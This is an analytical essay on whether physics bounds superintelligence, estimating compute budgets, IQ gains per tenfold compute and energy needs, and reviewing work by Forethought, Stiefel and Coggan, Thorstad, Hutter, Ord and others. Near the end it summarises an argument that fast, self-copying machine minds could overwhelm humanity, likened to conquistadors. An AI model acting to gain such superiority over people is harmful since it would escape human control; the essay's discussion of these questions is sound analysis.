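Light crosses 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 chip. If a mind has to combine information from all its parts before it responds, signals need time to cross it, so a faster mind has to be smaller. Takahashi compares this with the brain, whose response time of about a tenth of a second depends on its size and on the speed of nerve signals. The table shows how wide a machine can be if light has to cross it once per response.

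| Time per response | Greatest width |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds, like a brain | 30,000 km, over twice the width of the Earth |
| 0.1 milliseconds, a thousand times faster | 30 km |
| 0.1 microseconds, a million times faster | 30 m |

Cooling makes this limit stricter. Suppose each square metre of a machine's surface can shed a fixed amount of heat per second, and each operation releases a fixed amount of heat. A machine that responds ten times as fast has to be a tenth as wide, with a hundredth of the surface, so it can do only a hundredth as many operations per second. Each response also takes a tenth of the time, so the machine can do only a thousandth as many operations per response.

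Work that splits into independent parts avoids the limit, because the parts rarely need to communicate. An agent can also place copies of itself in different locations and let them act on predictions. But Takahashi points out that copies have to exchange messages to agree on anything. If the connection fails, they have to wait or risk acting on different information.

A computer that ran on all the sun's power would be slow to respond as a whole, because signals would take a long time to cross it. It would have to radiate 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a surface at 300 kelvins radiates about 460 watts per square metre. It would therefore need the area of a sphere with a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the sun. Light would take nearly half an hour to cross that sphere. At 30 kelvins, the computer could erase ten times as many bits per joule, but its surface would radiate 10,000 times less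 heat per square metre. The sphere would have to be 100 times wider, and light would take two days to cross it.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought adds up separate kinds of possible growth to get totals of 23 orders of magnitude of effective compute on Earth and 32 with the sun's entire energy output.

| Source of growth | Derivation | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Comparison with human learning | 12 |
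| Better chips | From 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule | 6 |
| More chips on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy | 5 |
| More chips in space | A billion times the energy again | 9 |

The figure for chips is six, which is the 6.5 from the Landauer limit rounded down. Current chip designs would supply about two of the six, and reversible computing could add more.

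Forethought bases its estimate for the number of chips on the electricity AI used in early 2025. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI used 10 to 20 per cent of that, or 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the total. Forethought assumes AI's share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses today. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000.

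The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average, of which AI used 3.5 to 10 billion watts in early 2025. Even 300,000 times AI's share would equal only about 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The next table shows how much computation various power supplies could support if every joule went into arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

| Power supply | Watts | FLOP per second with today's chips | At the CMOS limit | At the Landauer limit |
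|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large data centre | 10^9 | 10^22 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^28 |
| All the world's electricity | 3.5 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^27 | 10^32 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^36 |
| The sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^41 | 10^46 |

Energy and heat limit computation long before quantum mechanics does. Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, a machine doing 10^46 operations a second would need to contain only as much energy as 20 milligrams of matter, or 20 grams if each FLOP took a thousand elementary steps.

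The twelve orders of magnitude for better methods are the weakest part of the estimate, because no physical law sets them. Five come from comparing GPT-6, a future model, with a human lifetime of learning. Forethought estimated that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With that figure instead, the gap with human learning is under three orders of magnitude, and the total for methods falls from twelve to about ten.

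The other seven orders of magnitude are the middle of a range from four to ten, which spans a factor of a million. Forethought's reasons for expecting this much room are sensible. People spend little of their lives on focused study, their learning material could be far better, and the brain evolved by blind search under biological constraints. These reasons suggest there is room for improvement but don't establish how much. The brain's compute is also uncertain. If a lifetime of learning takes 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, as some estimates of the brain imply, the total for methods falls by two more orders of magnitude, to about eight.

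## Does physics bound superintelligence? The argument step by step

Many people infer from the limits on computation that physics also limits intelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. Some scale of ability continues above the human level.
2. Each further step on that scale keeps multiplying the compute needed by the factor that researchers measure today.
3. Physics allows compute to grow by only so many orders of magnitude.
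4. Therefore there is a highest level that anything can reach, and we can estimate where it lies.

Very little of this argument is needed to show that a highest level of intelligence exists. Bekenstein's bound means that a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite number of different machines, so on any scale that ranks them, at least one ranks highest. The scale and the slope matter only for working out how far above humans that machine would be.

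### An estimate in IQ points

A 2026 version of the argument measures intelligence in IQ points. AI models typically go from 10 to 90 per cent correct on a benchmark as their effective compute grows about tenfold, although some benchmarks need only a threefold increase and others a hundredfold one. Similarly, the share of people who answer a given IQ test question correctly rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of about 50 IQ points (25 to 70 points wide for most questions). If the two curves describe the same thing, ten times the effective compute is worth roughly 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

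At 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 takes 18 orders of magnitude. This version of the argument assumes that the solar system could support about 25 orders of magnitude more computing hardware than today's stock of AI chips, which would add about 1,250 points. After an allowance for better methods and for reversible and quantum computers, it concludes that nobody could build a mind with an IQ much above 2,000 in the solar system.

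The table repeats the calculation with Forethought's budgets. The slope describes what models gain from effective compute, so the budgets include better methods.

| Growth in effective compute | Gain at 25 points per tenfold increase | At 50 points | At 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 orders of magnitude (better methods on today's hardware) | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 23 orders (better chips and the sunlight reaching the Earth as well) | 575 | 1,150 | 2,300 |
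| 32 orders (the sun's whole output) | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

The smallest gain in the table is three times the gap of about 95 points between an average person and the top-ranked of eight billion.

### IQ above the human range

Above an IQ of about 195 there is nobody left to rank, so the estimate defines the scale by the difficulty of questions instead of by ranking people. If the chance of a correct answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent over 50 IQ points, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1. A 50-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by 81, and a 100-point lead multiplies them by 6,561. The scale can extend as long as someone can write harder questions. A mind with an IQ of 1,000 would find a question of difficulty 1,000 as hard as an average person finds a question of difficulty 100.

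This makes IQ an odds scale like Elo, and it shares Elo's weakness that equal steps in the odds need not be equal steps in ability. The odds scale also makes some familiar claims ambiguous. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who expect an intelligence explosion to produce machines at least "2–3 orders of magnitude" beyond the human level. If that means an IQ of 10,000 to 100,000, it would take about 200 to 2,000 orders of magnitude more compute at 50 points per order, which is physically impossible. If it means 100 to 1,000 times a person's odds of solving a problem, it would take 1 to 1.6 orders of magnitude, or a year or two of growth at the recent rate.

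A scale with no upper limit also doesn't guarantee that ability is unlimited. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an infinite METR time horizon would mean only that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, and that another system might still do much harder things.

### Whether the slope would hold

The figure of 50 points comes from matching the shapes of two curves, not from measuring the IQ of the same kind of mind with ten times the compute. The benchmark curve also partly reflects test designers' choices, since they avoid publishing tests that current models already pass and aim for ones that will stay hard for a while.

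More direct evidence gives a lower figure. On a set of IQ questions that do not appear online, the leading models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year over that time, so each tenfold increase brought 15 to 20 points. This may be an underestimate, because models are uneven and their weakest areas lower their total score. In the board games described earlier, the odds of winning rose about fourfold for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of 81-fold. If the odds of solving a problem rose at the same rate, a tenfold increase would be worth about 16 points. At 15 points per tenfold increase, the three budgets in the table give gains of 180, 345 and 480 points.

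Comparisons between human brains suggest a higher figure, but the evidence is poor. Taken at face value, the weak correlation between brain size and IQ implies that a brain ten times larger would add about 110 IQ points. But people's brains differ in size far less than this estimate implies. If 50 points took ten times the compute, someone with an IQ of 145 would have about 60 times the effective compute of someone with an IQ of 55. Most of that difference must come from how their brains are organised and what they have learned.

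All of these slopes describe minds near the human range that either evolved or were built with current methods. A new design could gain more points from each tenfold increase in compute, much as the Transformer gained more from extra compute than older networks did. Or each further point could take more compute.

Data is one reason to expect higher requirements. A developer who keeps model size and text in balance needs about three times as much text for every tenfold increase in physical compute. The 11 orders of magnitude of extra hardware that Forethought thinks possible on Earth would therefore need about 300,000 times as much text. Leading models already train on up to about 100 trillion tokens, so the total would be about 3 × 10^19 tokens. If each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived took in 200 million tokens by adulthood, they would have taken in 2 × 10^19 in total. Machines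 would have to produce most of this data themselves, through simulation, experiments or practice. They can already do this well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, but it is much harder in subjects such as geology or town planning.

### How much the budget matters

The estimated level of intelligence depends less on the size of the physical budget than on how many points each tenfold increase in compute adds. If it adds 50 points, a budget estimate that is a thousand times too high inflates the final level by only 150 points.

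A pessimistic budget for Earth might allow two orders of magnitude from better chips of the current kind, five from building more of them and eight from better methods. Together, these 15 orders would add 375, 750 or 1,500 points at the three slopes in the table. The budgets cover only how fast computers can calculate, so training a model for a century instead of three months could use 400 times as many operations and add another 130 points at the middle slope.

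Ord notes that our galaxy contains about 200 billion stars. Using all of them instead of only the Sun would add 11 orders of magnitude, or about 550 points. But expansion across the galaxy would be slow, and a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross it, so a single mind that size could hardly think as a unit.

Progress could also stop well before anyone uses all the sun's power, and Ord lists several limits that could come first. The best silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best neural network may get far less intelligence out of a given amount of compute than another method would. Training data may also lack knowledge that people never put into words. Two civilisations that ran into different limits could reach quite different levels of intelligence, so even knowing the exact physical limit wouldn't let us predict how intelligent real machines will become.

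### The claim that energy already rules it out

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that the energy needed puts superintelligence out of reach with today's technology. They calculate the power as

power of a superintelligence = power of one brain × f × G × s

where f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is how far it must surpass them.

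They take f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons takes about 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many, so Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts, compared with the 12 watts they assume for a real brain. They put the ratio at 9 × 10^8, although their own two figures give about 2 × 10^8. The simulation also runs about 30,000 times slower than life. They multiply by this as well and get f = 2.7 × 10^13. They set G at eight billion, because humanity makes progress collectively, and s at three, because they take a chimpanzee's brain to be about a third the size of ours. The result is

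12 watts × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 watts

A machine that has to surpass only one person would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts. The United States can generate about 1.2 × 10^12 watts, so the requirement ranges from about 800 to six trillion times American capacity.

This number is so large mostly because it assumes a detailed biological simulation. The speed of the Blue Brain computer implies that simulating a second of human thought would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Carlsmith's best guess for the same work is 10^15 FLOP, and he thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be necessary. Stiefel and Coggan argue that a machine can't reach human intelligence without the same amount of computation, whatever form it takes, and that "clever codes" are too rigid to replace it. They accept that a simplified version might need 1,000 times less computation, but say this would not solve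 the problem.

The table uses their values for G and s, but a different compute per brain and different chips. It includes only the energy for arithmetic, at the chips' rated efficiency.

| Compute for one brain | Chips | To surpass one person threefold | To surpass eight billion threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation (Stiefel and Coggan) | Blue Brain's computer | 9.7 × 10^14 watts | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
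| 10^21 FLOP per second | Nvidia H100 | 3 × 10^9 watts | 2.4 × 10^19 watts |
| 10^15 FLOP per second | Nvidia H100 | 3,000 watts | 2.4 × 10^13 watts |
| 10^15 FLOP per second | 200 times as efficient as the H100, near the limit for chips of this kind | 15 watts | 1.2 × 10^11 watts |

Using Carlsmith's best guess and existing chips, surpassing all of humanity would take about seven times the world's present electricity supply, which is less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Genewein and colleagues set a much lower bar for superintelligence, comparing it with tens of thousands of experts rather than all of humanity.

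Current AI also uses far less energy than the simulation would. By Stiefel and Coggan's method, doing one person's thinking for a 40-hour week would take about 13 trillion kilowatt-hours, over a third of the electricity the world generates in a year. The earlier estimate for an AI model doing a week of software work was at most 56 kilowatt-hours. Software work doesn't use everything a brain can do, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of more than 11 orders of magnitude.

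The largest figure in the table is only about 2 per cent of the sun's output, so it doesn't show that physics forbids superintelligence. Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to present-day semiconductors. They say that superintelligence is possible in principle and suggest that machines built from organic molecules on biological principles might achieve it. The calculation holds hardware and methods fixed, but both have improved quickly since 2023.

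In the forum thread *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a commenter disputes the claim that 10^22 FLOP per euro is a physical limit. The commenter points out that nature trains a mind with an IQ of about 200 on at most 3 megawatt-hours of energy, which is what a 20-watt brain uses in 17 years. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs $300. At the same price, a euro buys enough electricity for about 10^27 FLOP at the Landauer limit. Like Stiefel and Coggan's calculation, the 10^22 figure reflects the cost of present technology rather than a physical limit.

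### Bounded, and bounded near the human level

Intelligence almost certainly has a physical limit, but we can infer little from this about how close the limit is. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence would need an IQ 200 points above today's models. With Forethought's budget for Earth, physics would rule it out only if each tenfold increase in compute added less than about nine points. With the budget for the whole sun, the threshold is about six. The lowest estimate found above is 15 points per tenfold increase. With the smallest budget, though, each tenfold increase would have to add at least 17 points, so better methods alone might not be enough.

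In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) points out that intelligence has a maximum on the score he and Legg devised, which the theoretical agent AIXI reaches. He compares this to perfect play in noughts and crosses and in chess. Rescaling can hide such a limit. If a chess program's skill I rises steadily to a maximum of 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, even though nothing dramatic happens in the games. Hutter thinks the original scale makes more sense for chess, but that the real world may be so much richer that the right scale for it has no maximum.

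He says that humans may already be close to the best possible at achieving our goals, and adds, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He finds no good argument that humans are near the top of even the biological scale. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and humans than dogs, and speed doesn't explain either difference. He also says that a small gap near the maximum could matter a great deal, because in a contest between agents close to the limit, the slightly better one might win everything, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

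Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, are more definite. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems. They expect the level AI reaches to depend on how quickly returns diminish and how far effective compute can grow.

Thorstad argues, for different reasons, against the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving machines will get smarter at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Physical limits are one of his five reasons. For example, transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive.

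Thorstad's argument about compute resembles the IQ estimate. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible without a clearer idea of what "33 million times more intelligent" means. At 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, the same growth would add about 375 points. He concludes that steady exponential growth in intelligence would require compute to grow faster than exponentially.

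Thorstad says that his arguments don't show the singularity hypothesis to be physically impossible, and that they put the burden of proof on its supporters. This is a fair conclusion about the speed of progress, but it leaves open a slow rise to a very high level of intelligence. Ord also questions the evidence on compute, because the same progress in chess is linear when measured in Elo and exponential when measured in the odds of winning.

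Diminishing returns can also be weaker than they sound. Ord sets out a standard model in which better software lets a company run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. If A is the efficiency of the software, its percentage growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

where λ is how strongly extra researchers speed up progress and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

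But no real process could accelerate forever. Suppose, as in an old example by Solomonoff, that the speed of AI researchers doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that it would become infinite after four years. Eleven orders of magnitude is about 37 doublings, and the last of these would have to take less than a millisecond. Even the tenth would have to happen within a day and a half, and nobody could design and build new chips in that time. Ord concludes that the time each round of improvement takes would stop such growth, probably well before it reached any limit on intelligence itself.

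Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that physical limits exist but suggests they may be too far away to matter in practice. He adds that diminishing returns don't imply a finite total, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. But that sum grows very slowly, reaching only about 47 after 10^20 terms. A finite compute budget could therefore stop a process at a modest level even if the process has no limit in theory.

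### Speed and copies

The IQ estimate concerns only the intelligence of a single mind. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* lists three uses of better algorithms: more copies, higher speed or higher intelligence. Physics limits the total number of operations per second, which all three must share. By the logic of the IQ estimate, a model 100 IQ points higher needs about ten times as much compute to run, so its owner could instead run ten copies of the less intelligent model, or one copy ten times as fast.

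*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that speed and copying alone could produce overwhelming superiority. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the page puts the limit for neurons at about 100 spikes a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The page adds that such minds would never sleep, could copy themselves and could share experiences, even without any improvement in the quality of their thinking. It compares them with the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated much larger groups of people though both sides had the same kind of brain.

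The calculation shows what transistors could do, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as a forecast. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but nothing in physics seems to rule out the calculated speed. Light could cross a mind up to three kilometres wide fast enough for it to respond 10,000 times faster than a brain. If a brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP per second, doing it 10,000 times faster at an H100's efficiency would take about 10 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest data centres draw.

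Speed may not substitute for quality of thought. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that a dog wouldn't learn chess just because it thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that this is untested, and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might play a decent game, just as a computer too slow to recognise live speech can do so with a fast enough processor. Hutter argues that a mind running much faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per unit of thinking, and there may be a limit to what it can work out from them. He adds that if people were close to the maximum possible intelligence, they could understand what faster minds were doing by recording them and playing the recording back slowly.

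Running more copies can make up for a lower level of intelligence if someone can check the answers. On the odds scale, a mind that succeeds half the time on problems at its own level succeeds about once in 6,600 attempts on problems 100 points harder. If the attempts were independent, about 6,600 copies would be expected to solve such a problem once, and a problem 200 points harder would take 43 million copies. Copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, so the real numbers may be higher.

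Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent it is, though ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies of a machine, unlike members of a human committee, can share everything they learn, including the resulting changes to their parameters. They estimate that after another decade of growth at recent rates, for each copy of today's systems running now, developers could run more copies than there are people on Earth.

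Speed and the number of copies matter because the definition of superintelligence sets the bar at groups of experts. A group of 50,000 experts working for ten years does 500,000 years of work. Fifty copies of an expert-level mind, each thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, could do the same amount in a year. With the assumptions above, they would draw about 500 megawatts, or 50 gigawatts if doing a brain's work takes 10^17 FLOP per second.

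This calculation counts only thinking. If solving a disease depended on a five-year trial, the fifty copies would have to wait five years too. On problems that require only reasoning, the copies might meet the definition without being more intelligent than a human expert.
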